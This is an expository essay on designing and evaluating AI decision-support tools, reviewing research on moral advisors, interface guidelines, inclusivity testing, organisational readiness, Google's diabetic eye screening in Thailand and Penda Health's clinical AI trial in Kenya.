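Even if the ranking shouldn't follow the caseworker's morals, software might help the caseworker live up to them. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) wanted AI to advise people on moral decisions and warn them of their biases.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea further in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They observe that people often fall short of their own standards because they have no time to collect the facts, because intuition or emotion distorts their judgement, or because they don't do what they know is right. Software can process more facts, faster and without emotion, so people who tell it what they value should make choices that better meet their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment may not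 know which bin leads to efficient recycling, and the software could tell them.

The user would set the criteria, within "moral filters" that experts had chosen, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. The adviser would always give the same answer to the same kind of request if the criteria and relevant facts were the same. It might also use sensors to detect an emotional state that could distort a decision, then warn the user or suggest postponing a difficult conversation.

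This is almost the opposite of adapting to the user's mood, because Ruth's distress at 6 p.m. would produce a warning but leave the criteria unchanged. That would suit the housing office well. But the technologies Giubilini and Savulescu have in mind include clothing that monitors the wearer's physiological state and contact lenses that measure blood sugar. Few caseworkers would want their employer to have those readings, so only the caseworker should see them.

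### The objection that people's values aren't fixed

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that such an adviser assumes each user has one stable set of values. They mainly criticise the version by Giubilini and Savulescu. They think the earlier version by Savulescu and Maslen, in which users weight a list of values, is somewhat more realistic but makes the same mistake.

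According to Liu and colleagues, people hold competing values and weigh them differently depending on their experience, the options in front of them and how someone has framed the problem. So a user can never enter "true" values free of all bias. Liu and colleagues see this variation as something people need in order to respond to new situations, rather than as a defect. An adviser with fixed values would gradually go out of date, and its user might act on outdated advice several times before noticing.

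This is a strong objection to an adviser that somebody sets up once and leaves alone. Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer, because their adviser could ask for the user's criteria each time. Surprising advice could also lead users to revise their principles. A utilitarian whose adviser recommends giving half their income to charity might decide to give a third instead and adopt a milder view.

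But asking Ruth every time lets her mood affect her answers again. Her answers at 6 p.m. would reflect the call she had just taken, while her answers from last year might no longer match what she thinks. Sensors could detect that she was upset, but not whether the call had clouded her judgement or she had learned something from it.

Liu and colleagues' other main objection seems harder to answer. People judge the advice with the same biases that the adviser is supposed to correct, and they tend to accept what already suits them. The adviser could become "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If it also learned from which advice its users accepted, it would move further towards their existing views. For example, if it learned from Ruth's overrides, it would soon recommend families without her having to override it.

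Liu and colleagues thought that an adviser able to follow each person's changing priorities might as well count as artificial general intelligence. That part of the critique is out of date, because language models will now discuss anyone's dilemma in as much detail as the person types. Their advice can still be inconsistent. *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans’ ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024) cites a study in which ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on the same moral issue, and users tended to present its position as their own. Newer models may be more consistent, but an office that wants to use one should put the same case to it several times in different words.

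Liu and colleagues see more promise in an adviser for a single field, such as medicine, which has large numbers of records, trained ethicists and four widely used principles: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. A housing office has an approved rule, which avoids much of the problem of unstable personal values, but its records are more of a risk. Liu and colleagues doubt that an adviser trained on past policing would give ethical advice about dealing with Black citizens, and one trained on old housing decisions could learn to turn away the same people as before.

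### Designing for the user's own reflection

Poszler and Lange reviewed 45 publications on ethical decision support. They distinguish software that steers users towards a set outcome from software that guides them through their own reasoning. The housing tool steers users towards an outcome, as does their example of a tool that allocates scarce medical resources "sickest first". Software that guides reasoning might supply background facts, give arguments for and against each option, ask users to justify their choice and show its likely consequences.

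In *News relating to the UTEM Project* (2024), the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich announced ten design recommendations in this spirit by Poszler and De Angeli. IEAI warns that people who rely on software for ethical decisions could become less able to make them alone, and wants designers to preserve that ability and ideally improve it.

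The housing office could use both kinds of software. The tool would rank applicants by the approved rule, and the prompts for reflection would appear when a caseworker tried to override it. If Ruth tried to move the mother to the top at 6 p.m., the software could ask for her reason, remind her that the man had spent 25 nights outdoors and show her how she had decided a similar case last month.

Such prompts can still push people in one direction. Poszler and Lange quote the prompt "Would you like to see your decision reported in the newspaper?" Local newspaper coverage may well be more sympathetic to a homeless family than to a man sleeping in a doorway, so the question could favour the family however much danger the man is in. Poszler and Lange also cite an experiment in which details or pictures of the people affected strengthened users' motivation to act morally. A photograph of two children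 would probably strengthen Ruth's motivation to help those children. The software should therefore present both households in the same form and leave out photographs.

Reflection also takes time. If Ruth handles 20 files in an evening and spends two minutes on questions for each, she loses 40 minutes. Asking only about her overrides, perhaps three of the 20, would take six minutes. But then agreeing with the ranking becomes the easy option, and she may stop questioning it. The software could also ask her the same questions about two randomly chosen rankings she accepted, bringing the total to ten minutes.

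## Testing the requirements against users' needs

A design can meet one kind of need and fail to meet another. Ruth may find ten minutes of questions irritating even if they improve her decisions. The man sleeping outdoors never sees those questions, and what he needs from the housing office may have little to do with whether Ruth likes the software.

### What counts as a need

Researchers can only find out whether a design helps people do their task by watching them do it, not by asking which design they prefer. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. People affected by a decision also have needs that the user may not notice, such as a correct file, a reason for the decision and a way to challenge it.

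| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People read about a product and rate it | What they expect to like | Whether they would decide better with it |
| People work through cases with known answers | How well the design helps with the task | Whether they would keep using it |
| Designers describe how they work | What designers say they need | Whether the users of their products benefit |
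| Patients or applicants describe what happened to them | What affected people want, and what went wrong for them | How often the system makes mistakes |

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two sepsis alerts, one with a chart and one with a single line of text (the figures here are invented). Of 20 nurses, 15 prefer the chart, but on average the nurses judge 14 of 20 past patients correctly with the chart and 16 with the text. Although their preference isn't evidence that the chart is safer, the hospital can't ignore it, because nurses who dislike an alert may stop opening it. The patients may care most about how often somebody wakes them at night for a blood test.

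### Eighteen surveys about office software

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) studied what people think of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, with a separate survey for each. In a factorial survey, researchers vary particular details of a short written scenario and compare people's answers. Each participant read about two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. In the survey on efficient correction, for instance, both products suggested slide layouts, but only one let the user edit the layout afterwards.

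The researchers also varied how well the AI worked. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others read that both worked well only sometimes. Everyone rated each product on 13 scales, including control, trust and usefulness, then chose one of the products and explained why.

Li and colleagues collected 1,300 survey responses from people in the United States through a crowdsourcing website. They discarded two surveys because too few participants had noticed the intended difference between the products, and removed people who failed an attention check. This left 1,043 responses in 16 surveys. Of those responses, 904 (87%) favoured the product that followed the guideline.

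The researchers measured the effect on each rating by estimating how much of the variation in people's answers came from following the guideline. An effect of 0.32 means about 32% of the variation. They disregarded effects below 0.02 and called effects of 0.26 or more large.

| Guideline | What differed between the products | Preferred the one that followed it | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
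| Support efficient correction | Whether users could edit a suggested slide layout | 93% | 0.32 for feeling in control |
| Mitigate social biases | Whether image searches for doctors and CEOs showed women and people of colour | 94% | 0.30 for trust |
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Whether an explanation of suggested charts was available | 98% | 0.14 for trust |
| Remember recent interactions | Whether an email program listed recent files to attach | 87% | 0.02 for usefulness; the rest negligible |
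| Make clear what the system can do | A list of what a presentation coach checks, or a vague promise to help | 86% | None statistically significant |
| Show contextually relevant information | Definitions of acronyms from the user's workplace, or from a standard dictionary | 61% | All negligible |

The effect of 0.32 is the largest that Li and colleagues discuss, but they warn against comparing the guidelines because each survey described a different product or feature. Acronyms may have been a poor example of relevant information. Eleven of the 26 people who chose the standard dictionary thought the workplace definitions would limit their options. A nurse might have the same objection to an alert that showed only the three measurements the software had selected as relevant.

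The results for the presentation coach show that a preference can be weak evidence of a benefit to users. Most participants chose the product with the specific description, yet the description had no statistically significant effect on any rating. Some participants seem to have assumed that the coach with the longer description could do more.

Almost all participants wanted explanations, although they never saw one. Reading that an explanation was available was enough to raise their trust. Li and colleagues worry that people might trust a system more just because it has an explanation, even an uninformative one. A supplier could truthfully report that 98% of people want explanations and still sell software whose explanations don't help anyone spot an error.

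### Why some people preferred the other product

Privacy was a common reason for choosing a product that broke a guideline. When an email program held back notifications while the user was busy, three people objected that it must be tracking them. Four people had similar worries about the workplace acronyms scenario, and one of them handled sensitive personal data at work. The scenarios didn't mention how the products collected information, so these participants had inferred that software needs to monitor people to adapt to them.

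Others didn't trust the AI to choose for them. Six people in the acronym survey worried about mistakes or preferred to pick the definition themselves. Five in the notification survey wanted to keep control over interruptions, although participants on average felt more in control when the program held messages back. Letting users turn such features off would satisfy both groups, at least in an email program.

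Satisfying some user preferences would be unwise. In the survey on social norms, participants chose between a writing assistant that suggested changes politely and one that said, "You made a mistake." About a quarter chose the blunt one, mostly because they liked its tone. One said that its confidence "makes me trust it more than I trust myself". If the wording of a sepsis alert made a nurse react this way, the hospital would have a reason to change it.

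### What the surveys couldn't test

The quality of the AI made little difference to how much the guidelines mattered. Li and colleagues tested whether following a guideline mattered more, or less, when the AI worked badly, using 13 ratings in each of 16 surveys. Of these 208 comparisons, six showed a statistically significant difference, and only two of those were above their threshold of 0.02. Both concerned software that learned from its user's behaviour. When the AI worked badly, this learning did more to make people feel secure and willing to use the product, perhaps because they expected it to improve.

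Participants had read only one sentence about the AI's performance, and even the better product "sometimes made mistakes". Li and colleagues suspect that reading this sentence did not reproduce the frustration of using a poor product. The results therefore do not show that good design matters equally whether or not the AI works.

One of the two discarded surveys concerned the guideline to make clear how well a system works, which is among the most important for a sepsis warning. One product introduced its suggestions as designs "you might like" and the other as designs "you will like". Of 60 attentive participants, 22 couldn't tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Designers therefore probably can't rely on the word "might" to warn most users about errors.

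The researchers had tested every scenario beforehand, with five people for each version, without finding this problem. A hospital that shows a new alert to five nurses could easily miss a similar one.

All the scenarios described office software such as email, slides, spreadsheets and search. Li and colleagues chose it because they expected the guidelines to have little noticeable effect in a music app, and thought that experts, rather than consumers, should evaluate high-stakes products such as health software and self-driving cars. They did not set out to test whether the guidelines work, which they considered settled by earlier research. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft. The participants were also keener on AI than the American public, with 82% in favour of developing it.

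The 87% is good evidence about what people want from office software they have read about, but very little evidence about what nurses want. The method could still be useful to a hospital, because each survey cost about $375 in payments to roughly 72 respondents and needed no working software. A designer could survey nurses to discard unpopular alerts early, then test the remaining ones on old patient records.

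### What the average hides

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe an average user. Anderson, Li and colleagues went back to the same surveys in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (2021) to find out who had benefited. They used the answers of 1,016 participants who had also completed a questionnaire on their approach to technology. The questionnaire covered their attitude to risk, their confidence with computers, whether they enjoy technology or only want to get a task done, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by following steps or by tinkering.

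The researchers split the participants in each survey at the median, so "risk-averse" means more cautious than about half of the others in that survey.

In the acronym survey, where the guideline had made no difference on average, cautious people gave both products lower ratings than the others did.

| Gap between risk-tolerant and risk-averse participants, on a 7-point scale | Standard dictionary | Workplace definitions |
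|---|---|---|
| Feeling certain | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Not feeling suspicious | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Feeling in control | 0.4 | 1.0 |

These are big gaps for a 7-point scale, and following the guideline didn't remove them. A team that looked only at the averages would have concluded that the feature was harmless and that nobody felt strongly about it.

Other guidelines helped both groups, but not equally. Both groups rated the product higher when users could edit the suggested slide layout, but cautious users still found it less useful than the others did and expected to get less done with it.

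Anderson and colleagues also report that some guidelines closed gaps, but their evidence for this is weaker. Without an explanation for the suggested charts, cautious participants felt significantly less in control than the others, by 0.54 standard deviations. With an explanation available, the gap was 0.45 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. That change is small, and with about 60 people in the survey, it could easily be due to chance.

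Many of the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance. With ten ratings, five traits, two products and 16 surveys, the researchers could have made 1,600 comparisons. If the groups didn't differ at all, about 80 would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers chose which comparisons to test by looking at plots of the data, and corrected for multiple tests only in some surveys. The gaps in certainty and suspicion in the acronym survey are large enough that they would still be significant after such a correction.

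Products that followed a guideline nearly always served a wider range of people than products that broke it, according to the published version of the analysis, *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues, 2024). The people who benefited most differed greatly from one guideline to another. Products that gave users more control tended to serve more kinds of people.

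The traits differed somewhat between men and women. In the earlier draft, about half the women and a third of the men were at the cautious, less confident or more methodical end on at least three of the five traits. A version "for women" would suit only about half of them and overlook many men who need the same help. Designing for the trait makes more sense, for example by telling cautious users exactly what the software records.

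An earlier example required at least 18 of 20 nurses to dismiss a sepsis alert within ten seconds. Suppose four of the 20 are agency nurses who have never used the software, and two of them are the only nurses who fail. The design passes, although half the agency nurses fail to dismiss the alert in time. The designer should also write a minimum for newcomers into the requirement, and test more than four of them.

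### Growers and a frost warning

Some teams now look for such problems in decision support before users encounter them. In *“Over-the-Hood” AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025) followed three teams as they checked their own AI products. One product predicts how cold it has to get before a wine grower loses 10% of the crop, and marks the nights when the forecast falls below that temperature. The grower then decides whether to pay for expensive frost protection. Another product helps wine growers schedule irrigation, and the third explains how an AI plays a board game.

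The teams used GenderMag, a method in which designers work through a task as an invented person, such as "Abi" or "Tim". Abi is cautious, less confident with computers than her peers, and learns step by step. Tim is confident, takes risks and likes to tinker. At each step of the task, the team asks whether Abi would know what to do next and whether she could tell that she had done the right thing. The method is based on the assumption that a product that works for both Abi and Tim will also work for everyone in between.

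The teams found 83 problems in what their products showed to users, and their fixes addressed 47 of them. That is a good result for a method that doesn't require recruiting anyone. But the team members were guessing how Abi would react, and the five traits leave out much that matters on a farm. For example, a grower who can't afford frost protection on every marked night needs to know which nights are most dangerous, however confident they are with computers.

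To test whether the warning helps growers, the team would have to involve growers and examine their decisions. The team could show them forecasts from past seasons and count the nights when they would have paid for protection needlessly and the nights when they would have lost grapes.

### Designers as users of the guidelines

Guidelines are also products whose users are designers. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people from 23 teams at 14 organisations who had worked with Google's guidebook. Most were designers or product managers.

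Many used the guidebook for purposes other than designing an interface. They taught colleagues from it, built internal courses around it and cited it to win arguments. One researcher's data scientists doubted that her team's interview findings applied more widely, but they became easier to persuade when she could also point to the guidebook. Eleven of the 23 teams had written guidelines of their own, often because they wanted examples from their own field. A designer working on medical diagnosis wanted examples from medical imaging.

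Their main criticism was that the guidebook helps teams improve an existing product but does little to help them find a problem worth solving. One product manager described a data science team that had to predict when a search had finished loading all its relevant results. User research then showed that people looked only at the first three. The team could have followed every guideline on explanations and feedback and still built a feature that users didn't need.

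The guidebook has a chapter on user needs, and its worksheets helped some interviewees. Members of one medical team separately wrote down who the product was for and what it would do for its users, and discovered that they disagreed. But other interviewees joined projects after somebody had decided to use machine learning, so they rarely had the chance to ask whether the product needed it.

Asking users where they wanted AI didn't solve the problem either. One researcher found that they couldn't say, and that it was better to learn which parts of their work were painful. For example, a nurse might never ask for a sepsis score but complain every night about walking to another room to see blood results. A screen on the ward might help her more than a sepsis model.

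Yildirim and colleagues recruited people who already used the guidebook, so their interviewees probably like guidelines more than most designers do. Sixteen of the 31 worked at Google, which also ran the study, so the interviewees' criticism is more credible than their praise. Interviewees generally believed that the guidebook had improved their products, but several didn't know how to measure the improvement. They mentioned measures such as satisfaction and adoption, neither of which would show whether a doctor had accepted a wrong diagnosis.

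### When designers and engineers work apart

Even a team that has chosen the right problem may struggle to apply the guidelines, because many of them need designers and engineers to work together. In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) sorted 249 recommendations from Microsoft, Google, Apple and others. Only 65 were mainly about the interface, while 89 were about how users think about their task and the AI, 61 about the model and 34 about the training data. The recommendations covered what teams should achieve, but not how designers and engineers should share the work.

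The researchers then interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations. In ordinary software projects, designers specify what users will see and engineers build it, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. This arrangement often failed in AI projects. One designer received a finished set of content labels from the engineers and had to fit them on the screen, although they meant little to users. An engineer complained of receiving a detailed design document from people who didn't understand how the AI would work. Another designer was surprised that nobody had invited the design team to help label the training data, since the labels would shape what users experienced.

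Teams worked around the problem by showing each other details they would normally keep to themselves. Subramonyam and colleagues call these "leaky abstractions" because information crosses a boundary meant to contain it. For the sepsis warning, an engineer might give the designer the scores and raw data of 30 past patients, including some whom the model got badly wrong. If nine of them had no recent blood test, the designer would learn that "cannot score" will appear often and needs its own place on the screen. The designer might in turn take the engineer to the ward for a night.

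Successful teams also wait until later in the project to commit to a solution. All this takes time, and interviews can't establish whether users end up with better products. But the advice is plausible, because a designer needs to know a model's weaknesses to explain them to nurses.

### Cards for imagining harm

Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* that existing guidelines give designers little support at the start of a project, when changes are easiest to make. Their toolkit for this stage describes eight things AI can do, such as detecting or forecasting, and includes 24 cards about values and possible harms. Designers place the cards on a map to see where values conflict.

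The first version was a separate website. The 30 designers who tried it valued the content but found it awkward to leave their usual tools, so the researchers rebuilt it inside FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. They then watched 12 designers work with it. These designers reported that it helped them think about values and anticipate harm.

This evidence concerns designers' preferences and has the same weakness as the surveys of office software. A stronger test would give the same brief to teams with and without the cards, then ask independent reviewers to count the serious harms each team missed.

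### Asking the people whom the decision is about

The cards help designers imagine harm to other people, but can't replace asking those people. A design team may well think of "fairness" without thinking of a particular person affected by the system's decisions. The survey participants were potential users of office software and the interviewees built AI products, but none of them took part as the subject of a decision.

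The housing office could include applicants in its tests. After each trial of the ranking tool, it might show 20 applicants their own records and require that at least 18 can say which facts affected their ranking and how to correct a mistake. It should also record how many applicants find mistakes in their records. If six of the 20 do, the office has learned of errors that caseworkers' opinions of the software would not have revealed.

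Applicants' preferences need the same care as users'. Nearly everyone on the list would prefer a rule that put them first, so asking which ranking they like best is pointless. They can say much more about whether the form let them describe their situation, whether anyone explained the result, and what happened when they objected.

It also matters whom the office reaches. People who gave up before applying won't be on its list, so it would have to look for them through shelters and night services. The problem is harder for the hospital. It can ask patients who recovered from sepsis how staff treated them, but some of the patients the software failed most badly will have died, so only their families can answer.

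## Testing the requirements against organisations' needs

A hospital can listen to nurses, patients and bereaved families and still find that its sepsis warning fails at night. A designer can improve the screen, but only the hospital can supply the staff, time and rules needed to act on an alert. Someone has to be free to go to the patient when an alert arrives. The nurse needs to know which doctor to call, and whom to ask when a score makes no sense. The hospital should also decide in advance who is responsible, so that a patient doesn't get worse while the nurse and the doctor each think the other is dealing with it.

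### What a workplace needs besides an interface

Socio-technical designers treat technology, jobs and workplace rules as a single system. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, asked what this tradition and the newer AI guidelines could learn from each other. He narrowed 795 search results to 18 papers, took 44 aspects of good design from them and sorted these into eight groups: transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy, accountability, variance (offering several possible outputs), well-being and safety.

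He then compared the groups with eight heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he and two colleagues had published in 2022. They had built these from 17 papers and checked them against 306 problems in 13 real cases, from fields such as health care, manufacturing and education.

| Heuristic, in plain words | Related AI guidelines | Example on the sepsis ward |
|---|---|---|
| People can see how the work is going and get feedback | Transparency, accountability, privacy | Nurses can see who has answered each alert |
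| People can vary how they work and help to change the system | Autonomy, variance | Each ward decides when to go through the list of unscored patients |
| People can easily talk to each other | Well-being, accountability, parts of privacy | A nurse can ring a doctor who knows the patient |
| The right information arrives when people need it | Privacy, data quality | Blood results reach the ward without retyping |
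| Effort is in balance with benefit | Well-being, parts of fairness | Nurses who record why they dismissed alerts get fewer false ones later |
| Tasks, skills and technology fit together | Avoiding bias | Agency nurses get training before their first shift |
| People and machines divide the work efficiently | Well-being | Software copies measurements into the record |
| Equipment is dependable and easy to use | Safety | Every nurse has a charged phone |

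The two lists overlap a good deal, but Herrmann thinks the AI literature neglects how an organisation can make up for the software's weaknesses. Designers usually try to build transparency into the product. Herrmann argues that users who don't understand an output must also be able to ask a person, such as a data analyst, a developer or an expert in their own field. A nurse who doubts a score at night may learn more from a short phone call than from a chart, if the hospital pays someone to take such calls.

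Accountability that exists only in software has a similar weakness. *DiagLink* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that hands its list of possible diagnoses to a physician as soon as the physician opens the case. The system timestamps every change, and the physician takes final responsibility by signing the report. This leaves a clear record, but a physician who opens a case and is then called to an emergency remains formally in charge of a list nobody is reading, so the hospital still needs a rule about who takes over.

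Herrmann's comparison is a well-organised argument rather than a test. Only one of the 13 cases behind the heuristics involved AI, and he updated the heuristics from the literature without trying them in workplaces that use AI. He also concedes that socio-technical design has paid too little attention to fairness, because it concentrates on the people who work in a system. This focus mostly leaves out patients and benefit claimants.

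### Pausing a system that other people rely on

Many guidelines recommend a stop button, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions one. Herrmann warns that stopping an automated process completely can be risky, especially if some of the people involved don't know it has stopped. Suppose a nurse switches off the sepsis software because a faulty monitor keeps triggering it. The doctor on call, who doesn't know it is off, sees no alerts and concludes that no patients show signs of sepsis.

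Herrmann prefers temporary interventions, which interrupt only part of a process or have limited effects, and which people can easily reverse. The nurse could pause alerts for bed 12 for 30 minutes while somebody replaces the monitor. The other beds would stay covered, the doctor's screen would show the pause, and the alerts would resume without anyone having to remember to turn them back on. Temporary interventions also let users ask "what if" questions, such as how the score would change without the suspect pulse reading.

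Shutting the software down completely is still necessary when the whole model is faulty, for example if an update has mixed up two blood tests. The hospital then needs both a stop button and a procedure covering who may press it, who gets told, and how often nurses check patients by hand until the software is back.

### What business users told a software company

In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) asked people in industry what they need from AI agents. All three work for SAP, a large supplier of business software, so the study is also product research for a company with an interest in the answers.

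The researchers began with a workshop for 21 developers, software architects, product owners and data scientists. They drew up eight principles from the results and a review of earlier research, and 22 people then ranked these in a paper survey.

| Principle | Share of participants who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Human control | 65% |
| Reliability, safety and robustness | 60% |
| Data privacy and governance | 45% |
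| Awareness of the user's role and task | 45% |
| Transparency | 40% |
| Integration with other software | 30% |
| Working as a collaborative partner | 15% |
| Responsiveness and ease of use | Lower priority; no figure given |

Human control ranked first, but the group was so small that control's lead over reliability was about one person. In 12 follow-up interviews, participants said that control meant approving important decisions and being able to stop the agent, not supervising every step. They treated reliability as a basic condition for using an agent at all.

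Paimann and colleagues then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between designs whose features vary at random. The 107 participants, some recruited inside SAP, imagined a logistics employee using an agent to plan how to load trucks. They made 1,139 choices among 12 versions of the agent's screen.

| Feature added to the screen | Change in the chance that people chose it | 95% confidence interval |
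|---|---|---|
| Detailed status, next steps, data sources and reasoning, instead of a loading symbol | +37.8 percentage points | 31.9 to 41.9 |
| A warning on low-confidence recommendations | +22.5 points | 15.9 to 28.2 |
| A button to stop or pause the agent | +5.1 points | 0.0 to 10.1 |

The effect of the stop button was borderline, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers corrected for testing several features. Yet 86% of the survey participants had wanted to be able to intervene, override or disengage the agent. The difference is easy to explain, because nobody in the experiment needed to stop an agent that was loading the wrong truck. A company that designed its product from these choices alone might leave the button out.

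The experiment tested only features that the researchers had classed under human control, so it can't show whether transparency matters more than reliability or privacy. A "low confidence" warning represented "human accountability", but such a warning doesn't establish who is responsible for a badly loaded truck. Like the surveys of office software, the experiment measured preferences rather than the quality of decisions.

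In the interviews, participants wanted detailed explanations for high-stakes tasks and for new users, but experienced users cared more about speed once they trusted the agent. A company would probably welcome that change, although it may also be when people stop checking the agent's work.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-disease software shows that a good model can achieve little if the clinic using it isn't ready. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for this damage every year. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists.

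*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the software arrived. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes and emailed an eye doctor the images that looked normal, often in batches covering several weeks. The answer usually took another week or two. Some nurses sent images that looked abnormal by instant message and typically waited days for an answer. Nurses could often tell that something was wrong but not how serious it was.

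Google's model could detect signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. Nurses hoped to learn from it. Some also wanted it to back up their own readings, because doctors tended to dismiss them ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

Beede's team visited 11 clinics over eight months. The model was trained on high-quality images, and the system rejected any image below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It also had to upload each image. At one clinic with a slow connection, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., the nurse could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

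Rejecting a blurred image is sensible, and it follows the usual advice that software should do less when in doubt. But under the study's protocol, patients without a result had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a hardship for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses who saw no sign of disease in a rejected image thought the trip was pointless, and they wasted time retaking photographs.

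This matters to the organisation as well. Nationally, screening 60% of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million patients a year. If the system couldn't grade the images of a fifth of them, 540,000 would need a specialist for that reason alone. Each of the 200 specialists would get 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 every working day. The 11 clinics may not be typical, but even half as many extra patients would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

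Google's researchers changed the protocol rather than the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review ungradable images together with the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. A specialist can review 11 images a day far more easily than examine 11 extra patients.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients whom the Thai programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure includes referrals for ungradable images and poor vision as well as disease, so we can't tell from it how many trips were avoidable. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, which was prudent in a trial but means the study can't show how much specialist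 time the software would save in routine use.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who treat everything from coughs to heart disease. These officers have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's decision support tool, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI to check the officers' notes and decisions for mistakes.

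In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but averaged only 21.7%. Giving advice only on request is a flawed safeguard, because a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to ask.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice they requested. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 2024. In 62% of cases, the clinician changed nothing in the notes after seeing the advice. The reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of cases, whereas Penda's own earlier audit of 100 visits had found none. If the true rate had been 7.8% during the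 audit, the chance of 100 visits containing no harmful advice would have been about 1 in 3,000. The reviewers probably used different standards, or the tool had changed, and an organisation that relies on one small internal audit won't be able to tell which.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda rebuilt the tool. The new version runs in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that clinicians may open, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision. Several of the changes came from watching people work:

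- **Timing.** Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. The tool now checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on to the next.
- **The green tick.** Without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was on its way.
- **The threshold for red.** Early versions interrupted clinicians over gaps in the patient's history that Penda's clinics couldn't realistically fill. Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
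- **Speed.** Once many clinicians used the tool at the same time, it slowed down badly. Testing before release had missed this. Engineers brought the average response to under three seconds.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, about half the clinicians had the new version. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. At first, both groups finished between 35% and 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference.

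Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and clinicians learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, which was too late for the advice to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

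Independent physicians, who didn't know which visits had used the tool, looked for errors in a sample of the records.

| Reduction in errors compared with clinicians without the tool | First month | Main period, with active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month results for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance, but the main-period results probably aren't. Coaching seems to have helped, but engineers had also made the tool faster and clinicians had gained practice, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

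Other limits matter more. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged written records, and because the tool prompts clinicians to write more, some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

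Penda's way of comparing clinicians can also be unfair, because a clinician who rightly rejects an alert ranks as low as one who ignores a real problem. The physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, including visits where the clinician could not see the alert. It would be fairer to have a senior colleague review a sample of the unresolved alerts and count only the unjustified refusals.

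### What the randomised trial found

Four days after that rollout ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed the officers' patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that AI led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

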